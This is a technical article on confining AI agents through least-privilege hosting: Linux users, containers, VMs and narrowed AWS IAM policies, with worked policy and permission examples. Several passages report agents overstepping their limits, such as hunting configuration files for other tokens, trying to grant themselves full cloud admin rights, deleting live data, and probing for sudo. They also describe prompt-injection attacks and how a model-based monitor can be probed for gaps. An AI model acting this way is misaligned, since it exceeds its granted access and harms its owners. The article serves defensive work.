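# Least-privilege hosting for AI agents: separate Linux users, rootless containers and dedicated virtual machines compared with broad cloud credentials

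## What an agent can damage, and what limits the damage

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. An agent with a command shell can do roughly what a person could do at the same prompt. Least-privilege hosting gives the agent only the access its task needs by running it in a Linux account without administrator rights, a container, a virtual machine, or some mix of these. The common alternative is to run the agent in its owner's account, or give it keys to a cloud account, and rely on its judgement or on permission prompts to limit what it does.

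An agent needs a computer because it works by repeatedly running commands. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each round the model proposes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next. An agent fixing a program reads the source, edits a file, downloads the packages the program depends on, runs the tests, reads the failure and tries again. This requires a file system, a processor and usually a network connection. The jobs have also grown long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about its coding agent, describes runs of several hours, and research agents that the self-driving company Nuro leaves working overnight so that engineers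 find finished code in the morning.

A developer's own laptop is the quickest place to run an agent, but a program started from a person's account gets that person's rights. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents therefore gain file, credential and network access as soon as someone installs them. An agent repairing one failing test needs none of the access that a working developer lists for one such account in Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026). The account has keys for Amazon's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It also has SSH keys, which log in to other computers, and access to the code-hosting service GitHub. Settings files from dozens of customers contain "who-knows-what". For a while after the developer has typed the administrator password, any command can run as administrator.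 Scripts join private networks and log in to databases, the browser is signed in everywhere, and the mail program can send mail.

### Four sources of harm

Damage can start in four ways:

- The agent makes a mistake. One that was cleaning out a test copy followed folder links into the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them, according to a Reddit post covered in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.
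- The agent falls for a prompt injection, which is text in material it reads that it wrongly follows as instructions. A malicious note in a public repository reportedly led an agent to publish its user's private repositories, an incident cited by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.
- The agent installs a malicious package. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, as Pirch and colleagues report.
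- The agent pursues its task by means nobody intended. After a login error, one agent began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use, an example from the incident log in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Models have become much harder to fool with injected text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites attack success rates of up to 84% against coding editors. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in mid-2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with an automatic check on their commands, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. The attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, so the Claude result is weaker evidence about an attacker who tunes against the model in use.

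Once installed, a malicious package runs with the agent's rights, and the model's good judgment cannot restrain it. Automatic checks may not help either. By default, Anthropic's check lets the agent install any package that the project's own files already list.

Human approval is also a weak limit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Among those who had already seen fifty or more prompts, about 5% refused. The classifier that now checks commands in the user's place blocked 89% of the same commands, but still let through about one in nine. Better models and better checks make harmful commands rarer, but the damage from one that does run depends on what the agent can reach.

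### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The classic rule for limiting reach dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued for this mainly because it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the designer starts with no access and must justify each permission granted. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security, still teaches both principles from the original paper.

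The rule of least privilege assumes that somebody knows what a job requires. The developer of a phone app wrote it for a fixed purpose and can list the permissions it uses, and an outsider can compare that list with the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed purpose and no code to inspect in advance. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs permission to write, but it may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and need to read that too. Nobody could have written the permissions for either task before the user asked, and those for the summary can change while the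 agent is working on it.

Existing credentials are poorly suited to needs that change from task to task. Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. The injected instruction used the excess access to get private repositories published. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented that, but it would have been useless for the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code.

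Agents also tend to keep access after they stop needing it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that needs a second source file for only one phase of a job. An ordinary sandbox keeps the file accessible for the whole run. Most hosting arrangements have this weakness because they set their limits once, at the start.

An agent may not be able to set its own permissions reliably. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models, asked to set permissions beforehand, both withheld access the task required and granted access it did not. Sometimes there is no single right answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and found that roughly 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services,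 have more than one minimal set of permissions, and that these sets always authorise different operations. For Google the figure was 3.2%.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that software can compute an agent's permissions when it assigns a task, because the task arrives as text. Companies settled for broad job-based permissions because nobody could redo an employee's access for every task. The argument seems right when the text makes clear which permissions are needed, as with "comment on issue 745". It seems much less promising for "fix the failing build", where much of the work is finding out what the job requires. The paper's other point, which needs no prediction, is that an agent cannot misuse a credential nobody supplied, however capable it becomes. That favours adding access to an empty machine over trying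 to remove it from a full account.

### Blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change, destroy or spend without further approval. Working it out takes several passes, because access leads to credentials and credentials lead to more access. Let R₀ stand for what the agent's process can reach directly: the files it can open, the programs it can run, the network addresses it can contact. Add whatever the credentials found in R₀ open up. Then search the enlarged set for credentials, and add again:

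Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {everything that the credentials found in Rₙ give access to}

When a pass adds nothing new, the set is complete. This set, which mathematicians call a closure, is the blast radius. Parkinson and colleagues use a closely related notion, effective authority, which includes every operation the agent can bring about "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach".

For the developer's account described earlier, R₀ is the home directory, the installed programs and the reachable network. The first pass adds the GitHub repositories, the Amazon account, the customers' databases and every server that accepts the SSH keys. The second pass may add much more, such as passwords that someone left in a repository and the permissions of machines in the cloud account. A cloud machine's role is the named set of cloud permissions attached to it, and software on the machine can often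 get temporary credentials for that role from an internal address called the metadata service.

The size of R₀ is therefore a poor guide to the size of the closure. An agent confined to a single directory that contains an administrator's cloud key has a far larger blast radius than one with full access to an empty laptop. Removing a single key can also remove from the closure everything that was reachable only through that key.

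Credentials that can change permissions need particular care because they effectively include every permission they can grant. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. If the session's own credentials were enough to assign that role, as Anthropic's description suggests but does not state, the whole cloud account was exposed to damage even before Claude made the attempt.

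Approval works in the other direction. The developer at Illuminated Computing gave the agent an SSH key of its own but protected it with a password, and sends and fetches code on the agent's behalf. The key file lies within the agent's reach, and the repositories behind it do not, so long as the agent never learns the password. (The developer does worry that some future model might install a keylogger to get it.)

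Revoking access doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so it makes sense to compute the closure over a whole session rather than at a single moment. The result also depends on every boundary working as intended. A software flaw that lets the agent gain rights nobody gave it, or escape its container or virtual machine, enlarges R₀ itself, and estimating how often that happens requires evidence about the particular boundary.

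### Local authority and authority by credential

The machine the agent runs on enforces the limits of R₀, and remote services enforce the limits on everything that credentials add.

On the local machine, the kernel, the core of the operating system, is the main control on what an agent can do. A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, and the kernel checks each request against the rights of the account involved. All programs on the machine share that one kernel, so a flaw in it can undo the separation between them. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, each with its own kernel, and uses processor features to keep their memory apart. A program that has taken over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

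Rules inside the agent's own software are a weaker substitute for either. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports thirteen experiments on the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Individual tools did their own access checks, so the agent could use the shell to make a file write that the file tool had refused. Helper agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them. A kernel rule on the same file would have blocked both routes, since the file tool and the shell both write through the kernel. Using a model as the guard has another weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%.

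Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection by list, where each object has a list of who may use it, from protection by ticket, where anyone who presents a valid ticket gets access. File permissions are essentially lists, while for the agent a cloud key works like a ticket. The provider keeps a record of what each key may do, but it normally cannot tell whether the developer or the agent sent a request.

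A kernel can stop a process from reading a key, and it can block the route to the provider. If the process has both the key and the route, local confinement can't limit the damage any further, and the damage depends on the permissions the provider has attached to the key. Shutting down a virtual machine ends whatever the agent could do inside it, but a key that the agent has copied elsewhere keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

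Five arrangements for hosting an agent have serious supporters, and they limit the blast radius in different ways. Narrowed cloud credentials let the agent keep using the provider's services but reduce what each key permits. A separate Linux user shrinks R₀ by keeping the agent out of its owner's files, though the agent still runs on the same machine and under the same kernel. A rootless container also gives the agent its own file system, in which it can appear to be administrator. An ordinary user can create one through user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own user numbering. A virtual machine adds a separate kernel. The combined arrangement runs rootless containers under an unprivileged user on a dedicated virtual machine, so an agent that escapes its container is still in an account with few rights, on a machine with little else on it.

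## The case for cloud credentials, narrowed

Some agents need access to a cloud account because their job is to manage one. An agent that sets up a private network, adds a monitoring alarm or repairs a failed deployment has to call the provider's cloud API, the interface customers use to create, change and delete machines, storage, databases and permissions. Isolating the agent on a machine without credentials would protect the account but prevent the agent from doing this work. People who favour cloud credentials prefer to limit the agent's access rather than remove it.

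Amazon Web Services (AWS) expects agents to do a lot of this. AWS's *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (March 2026) describes a server that lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS APIs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In December 2026 AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, called agents "the new super users of our services", according to TechRadar's *We're building the foundation for the agentic era* (2026). He also argued that companies that can't trust agents will only ever give them small tasks.

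Cloud access also lets an agent fit the hardware to the job. It can start a large machine for a twenty-minute test, delete it, and start ten small ones for the next job. A single fixed machine would be too small for the first job and idle for much of the day.

Supporters can fairly claim that cloud permissions are finer than those of an ordinary Linux account. On Linux, permission to add files to a directory normally includes permission to delete them. AWS has separate permissions for starting and deleting a machine, and an administrator can limit either one to machines with a particular label. AWS also keeps better records. Its logging service, CloudTrail, can record which role made a call, what it did and whether the call came through one of AWS's own MCP servers, although customers must switch on more detailed logging to capture those calls. CloudTrail records only calls to AWS, not what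 an agent does inside a running machine.

The remaining argument is that a bad permission should be replaced with a better one, rather than the agent being taken off the cloud. The hosting company Railway took this view after an agent deleted a customer's production database through its API. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API and now steers agents towards a connection that uses short-lived tokens for projects the user has picked. Amazon likewise blamed a misconfigured role, not AI, for a brief outage that a newspaper had linked to an AI tool, and made peer review mandatory for production access.

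Both companies sell the access they are defending, but the point about undo is good. A 48-hour delay helps even when the caller was authorized to delete, and Linux has no equivalent for an ordinary deleted file. However, both repairs came after the damage. Someone has to notice a bad permission before an agent uses it, which requires knowing how the provider decides what to allow.

### How AWS authorises a request

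Suppose an agent asks to delete a file from S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files in buckets. The agent's software signs the request with a secret key, and AWS uses the signature to identify the requester, usually a role the agent has taken on temporarily. AWS then collects the policies that apply. A policy is a list of statements, each allowing or denying certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under stated conditions.

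AWS (2025), in *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, sets out the order of the checks. AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's own root user, which has full access. For a role in the same account as the bucket, the checks run roughly as follows:

1. AWS looks for an explicit deny. If any applicable policy denies the action, AWS refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow.
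2. If the company has set organisation-wide limits, they must allow the action.
3. AWS reads the bucket's own policy, if it has one. An allow here can be enough to grant access.
4. Otherwise, a policy attached to the role must allow the action.
5. If the role has a permission boundary, which is a ceiling on what the role can do, the boundary must allow the action.
6. If the credentials came with a session policy, which applies only to that set of credentials, it must allow the action too.

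Leaving aside the bucket's policy, the result is an intersection. Let O be what the organisation's limits allow, I what the role's own policies allow, B what the boundary allows, S what the session policy allows, and D everything that any of them explicitly denies:

Effective permissions = (O ∩ I ∩ B ∩ S) − D

If a limit isn't set, the agent's permissions depend only on the remaining layers. Suppose a role can read storage, delete storage and start machines. If its boundary covers only storage and the session policy covers only reading, the agent can only read storage. No layer can add to what the others allow, so a mistake in one does little harm if another is strict.

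A bucket policy can grant access directly to one session of a role. A permissions boundary or session policy that doesn't mention the bucket won't block that access, but an explicit deny will. For anything an agent must never do, an explicit deny is therefore safer than leaving the action off an allow list.

### One job, two policies

Suppose an agent has to read one bucket and start one type of machine on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A hurried administrator might write this:

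```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:*", "ec2:*", "iam:PassRole"],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The asterisks stand for every action in a service and every resource in the account. The last action, PassRole, lets the agent attach a role to a machine it starts. The job would run perfectly with this policy, so nothing would prompt anyone to look at it again. A narrow policy for the same job is much longer:

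```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-inputs"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-inputs/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:instance/*",
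      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"ec2:InstanceType": "t3.small"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1::image/ami-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:subnet/subnet-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:security-group/sg-EXAMPLE",
        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:network-interface/*",
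        "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:volume/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The final statement is there because starting a machine also uses a disk image, a network, a set of firewall rules and a disk, and AWS checks permission for each. If no other policy intervenes, the two policies permit the following:

| | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Read, overwrite and delete everything in every bucket, and change who can use each bucket | List and read one bucket |
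| New machines | Any type, from any image, in any region | One small type, from one image, on one network in one region |
| Roles on new machines | Any role in the account that EC2 can use | None |
| Existing machines | Stop or delete any of them, delete their disks and backups, open their firewalls | Nothing |
| Number of machines | As many as the account's quota permits | As many as the account's quota permits |

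Even the narrow policy restricts the type of machine the agent can create but not the number. It also doesn't let the agent delete a machine when it has finished with it. To allow deletion safely, the policy must require the agent to label each machine as it creates it, permit deletion only of machines with that label, and prevent the agent from adding the label to anyone else's machines.

### Ways to narrow a credential

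In guidance from April 2026, *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it holds. Customers can then judge each permission by how much damage would follow if the agent used it wrongly. Several tools can reduce that damage.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. A program takes on a role and receives keys that expire after a set time, which is an hour in AWS's sample code. Expiry does not reduce the damage that can be done before the keys expire, and an agent that can request new keys effectively has permanent access.

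A session policy limits what one set of temporary keys can do. AWS recommends attaching one for every tool the agent calls, so that a tool for reading data gets keys that can only read. This works well when separate software requests the keys and the agent sees only the result. In AWS's sample, however, the agent's own code requests the role and attaches the read-only policy. An agent with a shell on the same machine could probably request the role without the policy, because the permission to take on the role belongs to the machine and the policy is optional. The request should therefore come from outside the agent's reach, for example from a credential broker, which is a separate service that holds the secrets.

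People who use ready-made coding agents usually can't change how the agent requests its keys, so AWS tells them to set the limits beforehand. They do this mainly with a permission boundary, which a security team attaches to a role. According to AWS's advice on agent roles, the boundary still applies if somebody later loosens the policies underneath it. It also applies to everyone who uses the role, so a developer who shares a role with an agent must either accept the agent's limits or leave the agent with the developer's rights. Giving the agent its own role avoids this choice. On AWS's maturity scale for agent security, shared long-lived keys are the lowest level and a dedicated role for each agent is the next. AWS IAM for Agents, a service announced in December 2026, goes further by giving every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top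 of mind* (2026). The service is still in preview, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

AWS also lets customers apply different rules to agents and people who share a role. Its own MCP servers mark each request they pass on, and a policy can deny, for example, any deletion that carries the mark. The agent can't forge or remove the mark on those requests, but it can bypass the servers. AWS says that when a coding agent runs an ordinary AWS command in a shell, the request goes straight to the service without the mark, so the rule doesn't apply. For an agent with a shell, marking requests helps with record-keeping and can prevent some accidents, but it isn't a security boundary.

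A company's central administrators can set organisation-wide limits that apply to whole accounts. A service control policy caps what every user and role in an account can do. A resource control policy restricts access to resources such as buckets for all callers, including those outside the company. Both suit rules with few exceptions, such as a ban on deleting backups.

These limits are much easier to write if the agent has its own account (or project, the nearest equivalent in Google Cloud). In an account shared with the company's production systems, every policy has to separate the agent's machines and data from everything else, and one misplaced wildcard can undo that. A new account contains nothing else, and an identity in one AWS account can normally use a resource in another only if both accounts allow it, so someone would have to grant access to production data deliberately. The agent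 can then have broad permissions inside its account, including permission to delete machines, because all the machines are its own. This looks like the strongest case for cloud credentials, because it keeps their flexibility and nobody has to predict which of thousands of actions a task will need. It suits an agent that builds and tests new systems far better than one that repairs the production system.

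### Permissions that create permissions

Counting permissions is a poor way to judge a policy, because a permission that lets its holder grant others effectively includes them. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS sorts its actions into five classes: list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. Permissions management warrants the most suspicion because it covers editing the policy on the agent's own role.

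PassRole is a less obvious risk. It lets a developer who creates a machine or a small hosted program on AWS give it a role, and whatever runs there has that role's permissions. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* warns that allowing someone to pass any role can lead to privilege escalation. Under the broad policy above, if the account has an administrator's role that EC2 can use, the agent could start a machine with that role attached and run commands there. It would then control the account, even though its own policy covers only storage, machines and passing roles.

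The fix is to name the role that the agent may pass. A sample policy from AWS re:Post, AWS's help site, allows one named role to be passed only to EC2. An agent that must create roles is harder to contain. AWS suggests letting developers create roles only if each has a permission boundary and a name within a set part of the account's naming scheme. Developers may then pass only those roles. This approach should also work for agents, provided they can't edit or remove the boundary.

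PassRole also leaves no log entry of its own, so an investigator has to check the event that created each machine or program to see which role it received. PassRole can only pass a role to something in the same account, which is one more reason to give an agent an account that contains no powerful roles.

### Which limits stop spending

An agent can do damage by leaving expensive machines running, and permissions are a clumsy way to prevent that. Providers offer alerts, budgets, caps and quotas, but some of these only report the spending and don't stop it.

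AWS Budgets refreshes its spending figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, so a customer may pass the threshold well before any warning arrives, according to its documentation. An agent that started a hundred machines at $3 an hour each would spend $3,600 in twelve hours. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes how a budget can also trigger an action, such as applying a policy that denies new machines or stopping particular machines that are already running, but the action relies on the same late figures. Stopping machines also fails in a group that AWS keeps at a set size, because AWS restarts or replaces them, according to its own advice on budgets.

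Real spending caps are newer and less widely available. AWS has begun offering a monthly spend limit for a project to what it describes as a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops all its resources, so a runaway agent could take down anything that shares its project. The customer then has 90 days to act before AWS permanently deletes the project's data. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each Google cap applies to one service in one project, and caps are available for only four services, two for AI models and two for running hosted code. Machines and storage that are already running keep costing money.

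| Control | At the threshold | What can still cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert (AWS) | Sends a message | Everything |
| Budget action (AWS) | Blocks new machines or stops chosen ones | Spending before the figures refresh, and machines that AWS replaces automatically |
| Project spend limit (AWS) | Stops everything in the project | Little, but few customers have it |
| Spend cap (Google Cloud) | Blocks new use of one service | Running machines, storage and every other service |
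| Quota | Refuses to start more machines | Machines already running within the quota |

A quota limits how much of a resource an account can have at once. Quotas are crude, but they act immediately, and an account that has reached its server quota can't start new servers. They are also the only control in the table that doesn't wait for billing data, so a low quota works well alongside the narrow policy above. *AWS News You Can Actually Use In 2026*, a guide from the consultancy FivexL, mentions that AWS can now request higher quotas automatically as an account approaches them. This feature is convenient for a growing business but should be off for an agent's account.

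### How credentials reach a machine

Credentials often reach an agent through files or environment variables. AWS's command-line tool, for example, keeps a developer's keys in a settings file, and the agent in the Railway case found a long-lived token stored on the user's machine. Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes on to the programs it starts, so an agent started from a developer's terminal inherits any keys set there, even if it can't open any of the developer's files.

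The third way is the metadata service, which is easy to miss because it leaves nothing on the disk. By default, every EC2 machine can reach it at 169.254.169.254. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS's tools fetch and use the role's temporary keys automatically, and the service supplies new ones before the old ones expire.

A virtual machine can therefore have broad cloud permissions even if no keys or secrets are stored on it. If it was started from a template that attaches an administrator's role, the agent's first AWS command will run with an administrator's rights. Searching the disk won't reveal the role, but the machine's settings in the cloud account list it. Those settings should also be checked for machines in a managed cluster, which come with some permissions already. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* gives the example of machines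 that can attach network interfaces and discover information about their cluster.

The best remedy is to start the machine without a role, or to remove the role before the agent is on the machine and can copy the role's keys. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* explains that every EC2 machine still has an identity role, which identifies it to some AWS services. The keys for that role come from the same address as the keys for an attached role.

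Where nothing on the machine needs the metadata service, its owner can turn it off. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* adds that a company can use policies to insist on this for new machines, and warns that software which relies on the service will break. The milder settings do less than they seem to:

- Requiring the newer version of the service means that a program must request a token before it can request keys. An agent with a shell can request both.
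- An environment variable tells AWS's tools not to look for keys at the address, but the agent can clear the variable or contact the address some other way.
- A limit of one network hop on the service's replies can keep them from reaching containers that have their own network. It has no effect on an agent running directly on the machine.

Sometimes other software on the machine needs the role, such as a program that sends logs to storage. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows how a firewall rule can then block the metadata service's address for every Linux account except a trusted one. The rule disappears when the machine restarts unless someone makes it permanent, and a machine with the service's IPv6 address switched on needs a second rule. The rule also works only if the agent has its own account without administrator rights, since root could delete it.

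## The case for a separate Linux user

Running an agent as its own Linux user protects its owner's private files as well as the metadata service. The kernel blocks the agent from those files, and an administrator can give it access to individual folders. Supporters like this arrangement because it takes a few minutes to set up, needs no new software, and relies on permission checks that every Linux machine already makes.

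Those checks date from a time when many people shared one computer and each needed private files. *A⁴U²*, a small tool whose name stands for "AI Agent As Another Unix User", treats the agent as another user of the machine. *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that Linux can't separate an agent from its owner when it runs in the owner's account, because the two share a user number.

The biggest precedent is Android. According to its *Application Sandbox*, every app gets its own user ID, and the kernel uses the ordinary Linux checks to stop one app from reading another's data. Android's developers later closed apps' home directories to other users by default, filtered the requests that apps can make to the kernel, and gave each app a further set of rules that stops it from making its data readable by everyone. Android's example therefore supports using separate users as the foundation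 of a defence, but not as the whole of it.

OpenAI arrived at a similar design for its coding agent, Codex, on Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that ran commands under the developer's identity and tried to block the network by pointing programs at a dead address. Any program could ignore that setting, and Windows Firewall couldn't single out the agent's commands because they ran as the developer. Codex now runs the agent's commands as one of two extra local users, and the firewall blocks network access for one of these users. OpenAI calls this its preferred Windows sandbox. The design is not evidence that separate users protect secrets, because the setup deliberately lets both extra users read the developer's profile folder.

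### Setups from 2026

The developer at Illuminated Computing opens a terminal tab, switches to Claude's account and works alongside it. Claude has its own settings files, its own copies of the projects, and database accounts for development and testing that lack administrator rights. When a task needs sudo, the command that runs something as administrator, Claude asks the developer. They use Git to move code between the two accounts, so they don't need a shared project folder. After several months, the developer still prefers this to a virtual machine because everything needs installing only once, both can work in parallel, and any virtual machines Claude needs for a task don't have to run inside another one.

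*Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, from July 2026, describes a stricter version in which most of the agent's access is read-only. As a side benefit, the author's personal shell shortcuts stopped confusing the agent. The author has seen the agent check many times whether it could use sudo without a password.

Both developers run Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off, which Anthropic says is when isolation matters most. Another developer, in *Running Claude Code as yourself*, argues for isolating even a perfectly behaved agent, because the program it is writing may do something harmful when it runs. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* weighs the chance of a kernel exploit against the chance that a clever prompt would persuade the agent to break its own rules, and chooses to rely on the kernel.

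Two tools automate the setup. *A⁴U²* prints each command before running it, and *asb* (short for "agent sandbox") keeps a list of the folders each agent may use. Each also adds something the user must trust. *A⁴U²* installs a small program that starts as root to switch users, and *asb*, self-described as early software, changes the machine's sudo rules. Someone comfortable with a handful of standard commands can do the setup without either tool.

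### How Linux decides who can open a file

Every process has a user number and one or more group numbers, and passes them on to the programs it starts. Every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, which cover reading, writing and executing for the owner, the group and everyone else. On a directory, the execute bit lets a process reach the files and directories inside. Administrators write the bits as three digits, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. A directory with mode 700 is therefore open to its owner and closed to everyone else.

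An access control list adds entries for particular users and groups. It also has a mask, which caps what those entries and the file's own group can grant. Linux manual pages' *acl(5)* gives the order in which the kernel checks them:

1. If the process's user owns the file, the owner's permissions decide.
2. Otherwise, if the list names that user, that entry decides, within the mask.
3. Otherwise, if any of the process's groups is the file's group or appears in the list, a matching entry must allow the access, within the mask.
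4. Otherwise, the permissions for everyone else decide.

Unless the user is root, the kernel checks permissions on both the file and every directory in its path. A home directory closed to other users therefore protects its contents from them, even if the owner set loose permissions on individual files.

Linux distributions used to leave home directories open to other users, but the defaults are now stricter. Debian creates them with mode 0700. Launchpad's *Home permissions too open* (2021) records Ubuntu's change to 0750, which also admits members of the directory's group, normally just the owner. The new defaults don't alter existing directories, so those on older machines may still be open and are worth checking.

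### A worked example: alice and agent

Suppose a developer, alice, wants an agent to work on one project with her but not to read her SSH keys. She runs these commands once:

```bash
# Create the agent's account, with no sudo rights
sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent

# Create a group containing both users
sudo groupadd project
sudo usermod -aG project alice
sudo usermod -aG project agent

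# Close alice's home directory to everyone else
sudo chmod 700 /home/alice

# Create the shared directory
sudo mkdir /srv/project
sudo chown alice:project /srv/project
sudo chmod 2770 /srv/project
sudo setfacl -m default:group:project:rwx /srv/project
```

The 2 in 2770 is the setgid bit. On a directory, as Linux Programmer's Manual's *INODE(7)* explains, it makes new files belong to the directory's group instead of their creator's. The last command sets a default access list, which new files and folders inherit. Alice logs out and in again so that her new group takes effect, uses Git to clone her code into the directory, and adds a file of passwords, `.env`, with mode 600. The agent then gets these results:

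| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `cat /home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Permission denied | It can't pass through alice's home directory |
| `cat /srv/project/main.py` | Works | The group can read the file |
| `echo "# note" >> /srv/project/main.py` | Works | The group can write to it |
| `touch /srv/project/new.py` | Works, and alice can edit the new file | The file inherits the group and the access list |
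| `cat /srv/project/.env` | Permission denied | Mode 600 sets the mask to nothing |
| `rm -f /srv/project/.env` | Works | Deleting a file requires write access to the directory, not to the file |
| `kill` on one of alice's programs | Not permitted | The program belongs to another user |
| `sudo whoami` | Refused | The account has no sudo rights |
| `cat /etc/passwd` | Works | Everyone can read this list of accounts, which no longer contains passwords |

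The agent can destroy the password file even though it can't read it. Setting the directory's sticky bit would prevent this, because then only a file's owner, the directory's owner or root can delete or rename the file. But Git and many editors save a file by replacing it, so the agent often couldn't change alice's code. Keeping the passwords somewhere else is better.

Without the default access list, permissions on new files depend on the umask, a setting that removes permissions when a program creates a file. The common value 0022 stops the group from writing to new files, so alice and the agent could read each other's but not edit them. Debian 13 changed its default to 0002, which allows group writing. One administrator discovered the change by chance after about twenty upgrades, according to Debian's *Trixie enables pam_umask usergroups, which changes umask from 0022 to 0002* (2025).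 With a default access list, the umask has no effect. A program can still create a file with tighter permissions, so alice may occasionally be unable to open one of the agent's.

Access lists are also easy to lose. *asb* warns that Dropbox, most backup tools and, by default, the copying tool rsync drop them without reporting an error. The agent then usually loses access, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

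### What else a user number can limit

Linux can also apply limits on processor time, memory, disk space and network access to a single user:

```bash
# At most 1.5 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 500 tasks
sudo systemctl set-property user-$(id -u agent).slice \
  CPUQuota=150% MemoryMax=16G TasksMax=500

# At most 20 GB of files (the disk must have quotas switched on)
sudo setquota -u agent 20G 20G 0 0 /

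# No network, except a filtering proxy on this machine
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent \
  -d 127.0.0.1 -p tcp --dport 3128 -j ACCEPT
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent -j REJECT
sudo ip6tables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner agent -j REJECT
```

The processor and memory limits from *A⁴U²* apply only to the agent's own login sessions. If alice starts the agent from her terminal, through sudo or the *A⁴U²* helper program, its processes normally stay in her session and the limits don't affect them. Logging in as the agent, for instance over SSH, makes the limits apply. The disk quota counts files by owner, so if the agent enlarges a file that alice owns, the extra space counts against her.

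The firewall rules match the agent's user ID, so they cover every program the agent starts, including programs it wrote. They also block the metadata service. *A⁴U²* gives a longer set of rules that automatically redirects the agent's web traffic to a proxy, but the last rule appears to drop the redirected traffic too, and none of the rules cover IPv6. Anyone who copies firewall rules should log in as the agent and check what it can reach.

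### Confining commands without administrator rights

A user account is a coarse limit because everything the agent runs gets the same access. A test suite rarely needs the network, and a code formatter doesn't need the test database. Linux gives ordinary users several ways to restrict a single command further.

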